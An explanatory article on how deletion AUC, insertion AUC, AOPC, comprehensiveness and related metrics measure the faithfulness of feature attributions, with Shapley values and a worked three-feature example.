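# Deletion AUC, insertion AUC and Recall at k: measuring the faithfulness of feature attributions

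## Feature attributions, faithfulness and Shapley values

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one prediction. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Attributions are among the main tools of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the decisions of large, opaque models understandable. Dozens of methods produce them, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order of features and 0 no relation. Deletion AUC, insertion AUC (AUC is short for "area under the curve") and Recall at k are three measures of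 how good an attribution is.

Every attribution explains a single number, the model score. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw value from which the model computes that probability. The class stays fixed when the input changes. If the model predicted "cow" for the original image, the score is still for "cow" even when the model would label an altered image differently.

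In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the image classifier ResNet50 predicted "cow" as well as "sheep" for a photograph of several sheep. The paper's method, also called RISE, hides random parts of the photograph many times, records the "cow" score each time, and averages the masks, weighted by those scores. Pixels come out as important if the score tends to be high when they are visible. The resulting heat map was hottest on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data held few black sheep.

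Feature attributions also apply to tabular models, where each feature is a column. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", a requirement that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The model's input is a row of figures, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. An attribution scores each figure, and the lender can list the few that counted most towards the denial.

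Deletion AUC, insertion AUC and Recall at k depend on the order of the attribution scores, not their sizes. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) illustrated this for deletion and insertion in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, using a heat map for a bird classifier. They multiplied its scores by larger and larger constants and passed the result through a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences but keeps the order. The map shrank from a broad glow to a few bright spots, but its deletion and insertion scores did not change, because both metrics use the map only to decide which pixels to change next. Recall at k depends only on which features are in the top k. An attribution could therefore overstate every contribution tenfold without changing its result on any of the three metrics.

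A good ranking of features doesn't guarantee that the attribution sizes are accurate, and this matters because people do read the sizes. Gomez and colleagues checked whether the sizes tracked the change in model score as they revealed an image piece by piece. The correlations for eleven methods and architectures lay between −0.12 and 0.04. They were higher, from 0.10 to 0.57, when they masked the image instead.

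### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations, including feature attributions, that earlier work had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the given input, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

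An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. If the explanation only looks sensible, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because it has given them confidence on false grounds.

Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not measure its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model works.

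A faithful heat map can also fail a test based on human judgement. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, or cars by the road. A heat map that highlights the road is then faithful, but one common test would count it as a failure because its hottest point falls outside the box that a person drew around the car. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion largely to avoid this problem by removing human judgement from the test.

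For real models and real data, nobody has the correct attributions to compare a method's attributions with. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can label examples with true explanations for a method to learn from. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, connect this difficulty with a more general one in the study of causation. It is easy to change an input and watch the effect, but much harder to start from an effect and divide it among its causes.

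Artificial data partly solve the problem of measuring how much a feature truly influences a model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence the model, which may have learned to rely on other features. Faithfulness concerns the features that influence the model. To isolate that influence, they build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird pictures assembled from beaks, wings and other parts. Removing a wing still leaves a well-formed picture, so the drop in the model's score can count as the wing's true importance. Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a hole that has to be filled, and the filling may itself change the model's score.

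Without a ground truth, researchers rely on axioms that a good attribution should satisfy and on numerical tests of what it gets right, as Hama and colleagues note. Shapley values are derived from axioms. Deletion and insertion are numerical tests, and Recall at k compares an attribution with Shapley values. All three metrics give a graded score, not a pass or fail. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will match it everywhere, because simplifying loses information, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

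### Removing features

Comparing a model's score with and without a feature shows what that feature contributes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing explanation methods are based on this idea. However, most models accept only complete inputs. For example, an image classifier built for a fixed grid of pixels cannot run with some pixels missing. "Removing" a feature therefore means replacing its value with another.

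The baseline is the set of values that replace removed features. It may be zero (which makes removed pixels black), each feature's average, a blurred copy of the image, or random noise. A coalition is a set of features that keep their real values while the rest are removed. The term comes from game theory, where a coalition is a group of cooperating players. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, from the empty one (the baseline input) to the full one (the original input).

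A value function v assigns a model score to every coalition S. With a single fixed baseline, v(S) is the model's score on the original input after all features outside S are replaced with their baseline values. Other value functions average the score over many possible replacement values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight formulations.

An attribution explains a prediction relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so each gets half the credit. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature already has its real value, so the second gets all the credit. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and neither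 attribution is wrong.

### The Shapley value

A value function has too many values to present directly, because even twenty features have more than a million coalitions. A feature attribution has to condense these values into one score per feature. The obvious ways to do this conflict, because a feature may add a lot when it comes first and almost nothing once a similar feature is present.

Lloyd Shapley solved the equivalent problem for games in 1953. Players join a coalition one at a time, and each receives their marginal contribution, which is the amount by which the coalition's value rises when they join. Since this amount depends on who joined earlier, Shapley averaged it over all orders of arrival. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

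For feature i among d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those that come before, (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after, and d! orders in total.

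Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms at once:

- **Efficiency.** The values of all features add up to the score of the full input minus the score of the baseline input.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes the score, whatever the coalition, gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a model that averages the outputs of two smaller models, one can explain each separately and average the explanations.

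Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the formula for explaining predictions and named the result SHAP. They also showed that several popular attribution methods share the same additive form, a base value plus one term per feature, and that within this form only Shapley values meet a set of requirements closely related to the axioms above. This uniqueness holds for a given value function. The axioms don't specify which baseline to use, so they can't determine which of two ways of filling in the removed features is right.

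### A model with three features

A small model with three features will serve as the worked example for every metric. Its coalition values are these:

| Features present | Model score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| {1} | 3 |
| {2} | 2 |
| {3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 3.5 |
| {1, 3} | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4.5 |

Feature 3 adds 1 to any coalition it joins. Features 1 and 2 overlap, like two columns of a table that carry some of the same information. They score 3 and 2 separately, but together they score only 3.5 instead of 5. This shortfall of 1.5 is an interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

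Three features can arrive in six orders. The next table gives each feature's marginal contribution in each of them.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.25** | **1.25** | **1** |

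For example, in the order 2, 1, 3, feature 2 is added first and raises the score from 0 to 2. Feature 1 then raises it to 3.5, and feature 3 raises it to 4.5. Each row sums to 4.5, so the averages do too (2.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 4.5), as efficiency requires.

The axioms give the same numbers with less calculation, and the proof that the formula is unique uses the same idea. The value function is the sum of four pieces: 3 points when feature 1 is present, 2 when feature 2 is present, 1 when feature 3 is present, and a penalty of 1.5 when features 1 and 2 are both present. By linearity, we can divide each piece among the features separately and add the results. The dummy axiom gives feature 3 no share of the penalty, and symmetry and efficiency split it equally between features 1 and 2, at 0.75 each. That leaves 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 for feature 1 and 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 for feature 2.

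Adding up the Shapley values gives the right score for the full input, but for feature 1 alone it gives 2.25 where the model gives 3. The sum is 0.75 too low for every coalition that contains just one of the two overlapping features. Three numbers cannot reproduce all eight values, and this is the loss of information that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind. They also list, without endorsing it, a general assumption behind heat maps that the parts of an input contribute independently. Features 1 and 2 violate this assumption because they overlap.

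Even the ranking of the features depends on how importance is measured, although the model is fully known. Shapley values put the features in the order 1, 2, 3. Another method is to remove each feature on its own from the full input and record the drop in the output, which is how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a bird's wing. The drops are 1.5 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3, so features 2 and 3 change places. Removing feature 2 causes only a small drop because feature 1 is still present and makes up for part of the loss.

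Deletion AUC and insertion AUC both test a feature ranking on the model itself. Deletion AUC removes features in order, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the model's score, where lower is better. Insertion AUC restores features to a baseline input in the same order, and higher is better. Recall at k compares the ranking with a reference attribution of exact or closely estimated Shapley values. It is the share of the reference's top k features that are also in the ranking's top k.

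## How deletion and insertion scores are computed

Petsiuk and colleagues designed deletion AUC and insertion AUC for images, with pixels as the features and the probability of the predicted class as the model score. The same steps work for words in a text or columns in a table.

### The two procedures

Deletion AUC starts from the original input:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores, highest first.
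2. Run the model on the original input and record the model score.
3. Replace the next N features in the ranking with their baseline values, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat step 3 until every feature has its baseline value.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of features removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

Insertion AUC starts from the baseline input:

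1. Rank the features in the same way.
2. Run the model on the baseline input and record the model score.
3. Give the next N features in the ranking their real values back, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat step 3 until the original input is complete.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of features restored, and calculate the area under the curve.

Call the recorded scores s₀, s₁, …, s_K, where K is the number of rounds. Straight lines between neighbouring points divide the area into K trapezoids of equal width, so both metrics have the same formula:

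AUC = (1/K) × Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. Only the inputs differ. If Tₖ is the set of features changed in the first k rounds, then sₖ is the score with everything except Tₖ present in deletion, and the score with only Tₖ present in insertion.

With a good ranking, the score falls sharply early in deletion, leaving a small area under the curve, and rises early in insertion, giving a large one. Hama and colleagues report a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, which they interpret to mean that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the classifier completely stopped recognizing the bird. That interpretation is exact only if the score stays at 1 and then drops to 0 in a single step, but a gradual decline can produce the same area.

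Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each metric. For deletion, they set removed pixels to zero. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pasting real pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. If the first inserted pixels form an oval, for example, the classifier may confidently predict "balloon". Blur would not work for deletion, which aims to make the classifier fail as quickly as possible, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two original metrics therefore have different value functions, and the choice of baseline can also change which attribution method scores best.

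### Both metrics on the three-feature example

The three-feature example uses the same baseline for both metrics and changes one feature per round. Dividing the sum of the trapezoid areas by 3 × 4.5, the number of rounds times the full score, puts the result between 0 and 1. The table compares the Shapley order (1, 2, 3) with the order (1, 3, 2).

| Metric and order | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Sum of trapezoids | AUC |
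|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.648 |
| Insertion, 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 9.25 | 0.685 |
| Deletion, 1, 2, 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6.25 | 0.463 |
| Deletion, 1, 3, 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7.25 | 0.537 |

The best order is 1, 3, 2 for insertion and 1, 2, 3 for deletion. They differ because features 1 and 2 overlap. Once insertion has restored feature 1, restoring feature 2 adds only 0.5 to the model's output and restoring feature 3 adds 1, so feature 3 comes next. Once deletion has removed feature 1, nothing makes up for the loss of feature 2, so removing it lowers the output by 2 points, while removing feature 3 lowers it by only 1.

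If the features did not interact, the two areas would add up to 1 for any order, and the metrics would always rank any two orders the same way. Here the areas add up to 1.11 and 1.22 for the two orders.

### Choices that change the number

The user chooses N, the number of features changed per round. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so changing them one at a time takes more than 50,000 model runs for a single curve. Changing 224 at a time takes 224 rounds. Larger rounds need fewer model runs but lose detail, because the order of features within a round no longer matters and the curve is a straight line between the scores before and after the round. In the three-feature example, removing the top two features together and then the last one changes the deletion AUC from 0.463 to 0.444 for the order 1, 2, 3 and from 0.537 to 0.556 for the order 1, 3, 2.

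Studies also differ in how many pixels they delete or insert. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most use all of them, but some use only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50%. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine both scores anyway. The ranking of a few pixels can therefore affect the scores more than the ranking of all the others.

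Many heat maps have a lower resolution than the image they explain. Gomez and colleagues therefore mask the whole block of pixels under one heat map cell at a time. For a 7 × 7 map of a 224 × 224 image, this takes 49 rounds, each masking a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

Changing the resolution of the map can improve one metric and worsen the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of its own attribution method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Finer grids gave better deletion scores and coarser grids gave better insertion scores. The paper attributes the insertion result to spread-out maps restoring more of the secondary evidence early on, when insertion starts from a black image. It recommends deletion over insertion because deletion begins near the original image. A complete deletion run ends at the same black image, but the score is usually low by then, so those last inputs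 add little area under the curve.

Another choice is whether to use the model's probability or its logit as the score. Probability has a fixed range from 0 to 1, but it doesn't change evenly with the logit. In a two-class model, a logit that falls in equal steps from 6 to 4, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.998, 0.982, 0.881 and 0.5. The first step barely lowers the probability, although each step removes the same amount of evidence. With more than two classes, the probability of the predicted class can also fall because the logit of another class has risen. Sarpong and Commey use the logit of the chosen class in their survey. Logits have no fixed range, so areas computed from them are hard to compare without rescaling.

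Some versions only check whether the model's decision changes. *TimeREISE* (2022), a method for time series, computes both areas from classification accuracy, which leaves out any change in the score that doesn't change the decision. Suppose the three-feature model approves a loan when its score is above 2.5. Deletion overturns the approval in the second round under either order, so the two orders tie. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, would be a poor score because it is equally low whether the model is sure of the original class or has become sure of a different one.

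Models that don't classify need a different score. An object detector, for example, outputs boxes with labels, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracks the similarity between the detection to be explained and the detector's output on the altered image.

The last choice is how to normalise the scores. Gomez and colleagues divide every score on a curve by the highest score on that curve. This is harmless if the original image has the highest score. But hiding a distracting background can raise the score above its starting value, and how far it rises depends on the ranking, so two attributions of the same prediction may be divided by different numbers. Dividing by the original score, as in the three-feature example, avoids this problem.

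In regression, the score may be far from zero for both the original input and the baseline. Hama and colleagues therefore subtract the area under a straight line between the first and last scores. In the three-feature example, the area under this line is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves insertion areas of 0.148 and 0.185. Every ranking of the same features starts and ends at the same scores, so the subtraction never changes which ranking is better.

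### Related metrics and their names

The idea behind deletion is older than RISE. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, called their version region perturbation. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the regions with random noise, most relevant first. They stopped after 100 regions, which covered 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the noise. Their metric is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

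AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (s₀ − sₖ)

where L is the number of regions replaced and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. Samek and colleagues then averaged the result over 5,040 images. A high AOPC is good, because it means that the score dropped quickly. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for the same inputs and the same averaging weights, the average drop equals the original score minus the deletion AUC. AOPC and deletion AUC are then the same test, one measured from above the curve and the other from below.

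Samek and colleagues called this order "most relevant first" (MoRF) and also tried "least relevant first" (LeRF). With a single baseline, a complete LeRF run is an insertion test in reverse, so the area under the curve is the same. In the three-feature example with the order 1, 2, 3, removing feature 3, then 2, then 1 lowers the score from 4.5 to 3.5, 3 and then 0, which are the insertion scores in reverse order.

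They also proposed the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), which is the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. For complete runs with one baseline, this is insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. In the three-feature example, the difference is 0.185 for the order 1, 2, 3 and 0.148 for 1, 3, 2, so the combined score ranks 1, 2, 3 as better, as deletion AUC does. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected gap for a random order is zero, even when features interact, which gives the score a natural zero. However, a single number doesn't show that deletion and insertion AUC ranked the two orders differently.

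In language processing, the usual names are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined them for rationales, the snippets of text that support a prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the rationale, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. High comprehensiveness is good and, confusingly, so is low sufficiency. In the three-feature example, if the rationale is the top two features of the order 1, 2, 3, comprehensiveness is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 and sufficiency is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.

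For attributions, which rank all the words, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over rationales made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or parts of words). Others average over every possible length. "Comprehensiveness" may therefore refer to a single drop, the mean of five drops, or the mean over all lengths.

In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) compute inclusion AUC and exclusion AUC by keeping or masking the top k% of features and measuring how often the model's prediction agrees with its original one. Their version also shuffles the order of the features in the altered input, because their method separates the effect of a feature's value from that of its position.

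Nearly all these metrics differ only in whether the model receives the top features or everything except them, and in how they use the resulting score.

| Metric | Features present | Quantity averaged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC, MoRF curve | all but the top ones | model score | lower |
| AOPC, comprehensiveness | all but the top ones | drop from the original score | higher |
| Exclusion AUC | all but the top ones | agreement with the original prediction | lower |
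| Insertion AUC, LeRF curve | only the top ones | model score | higher |
| Sufficiency | only the top ones | drop from the original score | lower |
| Inclusion AUC | only the top ones | agreement with the original prediction | higher |

### Measuring the size of attribution scores

Gomez and colleagues proposed additional metrics because deletion and insertion AUC ignore the sizes of the attribution scores. One of them, sparsity, is the highest score in a heat map divided by the mean score, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. A map with a few bright spots therefore has higher sparsity than a diffuse one. Sparsity describes only the map's appearance, since its calculation doesn't use the model's output.

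Deletion correlation and insertion correlation take the sizes of the attribution scores into account by correlating them with the change in model score in each round. Gomez and colleagues tested six kinds of heat map on one ResNet50 bird classifier. RISE had the highest deletion correlation, at 0.57, while the other five lay between 0.31 and 0.36, but it came only fourth on deletion AUC, which depends on the ranking of the scores and not their sizes.

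However, the correlation can be low even when the sizes are right. In the three-feature example, the exact Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order raises the score by 3, 0.5 and 1, and these increases have a correlation of 0.93 with the Shapley values. Deleting them in the same order lowers the score by 1.5, 2 and 1, and these decreases have a correlation of only 0.19. The correlations differ because each Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over many coalitions, while a single curve includes its contribution to only one.

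### Comparing scores across models

A raw score means little without something to compare it with. *ICE* (2026) tested comprehensiveness on the written reasoning of ten language models, across 120 combinations of model, task and metric. It checked whether raw comprehensiveness passed a threshold of 0.5 and whether the chosen tokens beat random ones often enough. The two tests disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those, only the raw score was favourable. Removing almost any tokens damaged the output, so random choices scored nearly as well. Samek and colleagues had avoided this problem by plotting AOPC results relative to a random order.

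Scores are also hard to compare between models, as the RISE results show. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE and three other attribution methods on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and the less accurate VGG16. RISE had a better insertion score on ResNet50 (0.727 against 0.666) but a worse deletion score (0.108 against 0.098), and the other three methods show the same pattern. The paper says the scores were better for ResNet50, which is true only of insertion. A model that is more confident throughout would have a larger area under both curves, whatever the quality of the explanations.

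*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem using two linear models whose correct attributions are known. Each model takes four features, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Because every feature equals 1, the weights are the true contributions. The correct attribution scores an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature and loses most of its output when that feature is removed.

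Interactions have an even larger effect. Another of their models needs only one feature from each of two pairs, and its AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 depending on the order of removal. For a model that needs both features of each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst possible attribution for this model scores higher than the best possible one for the other.

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach for the given model and input, and to rescale:

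Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

They define AOPC as the average drop over all removals, excluding the starting point. In the three-feature example, the six removal orders give values between 2.17 and 3.17. The order 1, 3, 2 has an AOPC of 2.83, which becomes 0.67 after normalisation.

Trying every order is feasible only for short inputs. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² model runs, where N is now the number of features, compared with N runs for plain AOPC. A beam size of 5 (B = 5) was enough for most of their datasets. AG-News, a dataset of news articles, needed 1,000, possibly because some groups of words have to be removed together before the prediction changes. With a beam size of 5, a 512-token text took about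 ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first but poor for the second. The next table shows how much normalisation changed the rankings on longer texts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

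| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation almost completely changed the ranking of models by comprehensiveness on AG-News, but did not change their ranking by sufficiency on SNLI. The ranking of attribution methods within one model was much more stable. For any single input, all methods have the same lowest and highest values, so rescaling cannot reorder them. Their average scores can change order only because the range differs between inputs.

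Raw scores are therefore usually adequate for comparing methods on one model, but not for comparing models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared raw AOPC across models, and argue that the studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

Scores still differed widely between models after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, though both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently, less well, but they have not tested this.

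## Which feature order earns the best deletion and insertion scores

Computing normalised AOPC requires the highest and lowest scores any order can reach, but 20 features can be ordered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. Hama and colleagues derived a formula for the area under the curve that shows what makes an order score well. It also shows when sorting features by their Shapley values gives the best order and when another order scores better.

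### The area formula

The formula splits the value function into pieces, one for each set of features u. The piece for a single feature is the amount it adds to the baseline score when it is the only feature present. The piece for a pair is its interaction. In general,

Δ(u) = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |w|) × v(w)

where the sum runs over every subset w of u, including the empty set and u itself. For the three-feature example, this gives the same four pieces as before: 3, 2 and 1 for the single features and −1.5 for the pair {1, 2}. The score of a coalition is the sum of the pieces for all the sets inside it.

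During insertion, the coalition grows by one feature per round. A piece enters the model score in the round that restores the last member of its set, and it stays until the end. Suppose that this last member has position L(u) in the order. With n features there are n + 1 recorded scores, and n − L(u) + 1 of them contain the piece. Adding up all the scores therefore gives

Insertion sum = Σ (n − L(u) + 1) × Δ(u)

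where the sum runs over all sets of features, and L is 0 for the empty set. This sum exceeds the trapezoid area by half of the first and last scores. Those two scores are the same for every order, so the sum and the area always rank orders the same way.

For the order 1, 2, 3, the formula gives 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 11. For 1, 3, 2, it gives 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 11.5. Moving feature 2 to the end loses 1 point, because the smaller effect of feature 3 counts twice and the larger effect of feature 2 only once. But it gains 1.5 points, because the overlap penalty is subtracted once instead of twice.

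A high insertion score therefore requires accounting for interactions as well as putting the largest separate effects first. All the members of a positive interaction should come early, and at least one member of a negative interaction should come late.

In deletion, a piece stays in the score until the round that removes the first member of its set. If that member has position F(u), then F(u) of the recorded scores contain the piece, so

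Deletion sum = Σ F(u) × Δ(u)

where F is n + 1 for the empty set, and lower is better. The next table gives both sums for all six orders of the three-feature example.

| Order | Scores during insertion | Insertion sum | Deletion sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | **8.5** |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | **11.5** | 9.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
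| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 | 11 |
| **Average** | | 10 | 10 |

With a single baseline, deletion is insertion in reverse, so the deletion sum of any order equals the insertion sum of the reverse order. The best deletion order is therefore the reverse of the worst insertion order. Here, the worst insertion order is 3, 2, 1, so the best deletion order is 1, 2, 3.

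In this example, the Shapley order is the best for deletion but not for insertion. A small change to the model reverses this. Suppose the three features add 1.5, 0.5 and 1 separately, and features 1 and 2 add another 1.5 when both are present. The Shapley values are still 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The Shapley order now has the best insertion sum (9.5), but the best deletion order is 1, 3, 2, with a sum of 6.5 compared with 7 for the Shapley order. The Shapley order is therefore not the best for insertion when features 1 and 2 overlap, or for deletion when they reinforce each other.

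### What a random order scores

The formula also gives the average score over all orders, which is a useful reference point for judging an attribution. In a random order of n features, the last member of a set of size |u| has an average position of |u|(n + 1)/(|u| + 1). For a single feature this is the middle of the order, and for the later member of a pair it is about two thirds of the way along. Putting these positions into the formula gives

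Expected insertion sum = (n + 1) × Σ Δ(u) / (|u| + 1)

In the three-feature example, this is 4 × (6/2 − 1.5/3) = 10, the average in the table.

The area above the straight line between the first and last scores, which Hama and colleagues use for regression, has an expected value of

(n + 1)/2 × Σ Δ(u) × (1 − |u|) / (1 + |u|)

where the sum leaves out the empty set. Single features contribute nothing to it, because 1 − |u| is zero for them. If the features don't interact, a random order therefore scores zero on average, and any positive area is evidence of a better-than-random ranking. Interactions of two or more features contribute with the opposite sign. In the three-feature example, the straight line has a sum of 9, so a random order scores 1 above it on average. The order 2, 1, 3 also scores exactly 1, which is no better than chance.

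This effect can be large in real models. Hama and colleagues trained a neural network on particle collisions recorded at CERN, then paired collisions at random, using one as the input and the other as the baseline. Random feature orders had an average area of 3.80 for insertion and −3.80 for deletion, with deletion measured so that higher is better. An attribution that scored 3 on insertion would therefore be above zero but worse than the average random order. Adding the insertion and deletion areas avoids this problem because their averages for random orders cancel out.

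### When the Shapley order is the best one

In an additive model, all interactions are zero, so a given feature adds the same amount to every coalition. That amount is its Shapley value. The insertion sum multiplies the contribution of the first feature inserted by n, the second by n − 1, and so on down to 1. The sum is highest when larger contributions get larger multipliers, so the best order sorts features by Shapley value from highest to lowest. The same order is best for deletion.

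Hama and colleagues extend this result to any strictly increasing function of an additive model. The main example is logistic regression, which adds up the features' contributions to a logit and converts the total into a probability. This conversion makes the features interact in their effect on the probability. If the baseline logit is −2 and three features add 3, 2 and 1 to it, the first feature alone raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73 and the second alone raises it to 0.50. Together they raise it to 0.95, which is 0.16 lower than it would be if their separate effects added up.

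These interactions don't change the best order. Swapping two neighbouring features in the ranking changes only one point on the curve, the score after the first of the two. That score is higher if the feature with the larger contribution to the logit comes first. A swap therefore improves any order that has a smaller contribution directly before a larger one, so the sorted order is best. The feature with the larger contribution also adds more to every coalition that contains neither of the two, so it has the larger Shapley value.

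The result also covers log-linear models and naive Bayes classifiers. If the increasing function is also differentiable, integrated gradients gives the same order. This method adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and needs far fewer model runs than computing exact Shapley values.

Other models with three or more features have no such guarantee. The three-feature example is one case of a family in which Hama and colleagues let the size of the interaction between features 1 and 2, A, vary. The insertion sum is 14 + 2A for the order 1, 2, 3 and 13 + A for the order 1, 3, 2. The Shapley order is 1, 2, 3 whenever A is above −2, but 1, 3, 2 has the higher sum whenever A is below −1, so the Shapley order is not the best one when A is between −2 and −1.

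The two measures disagree because they weight interactions differently, which does not make either one wrong. Hama and colleagues regard each as a reasonable proxy for the other.

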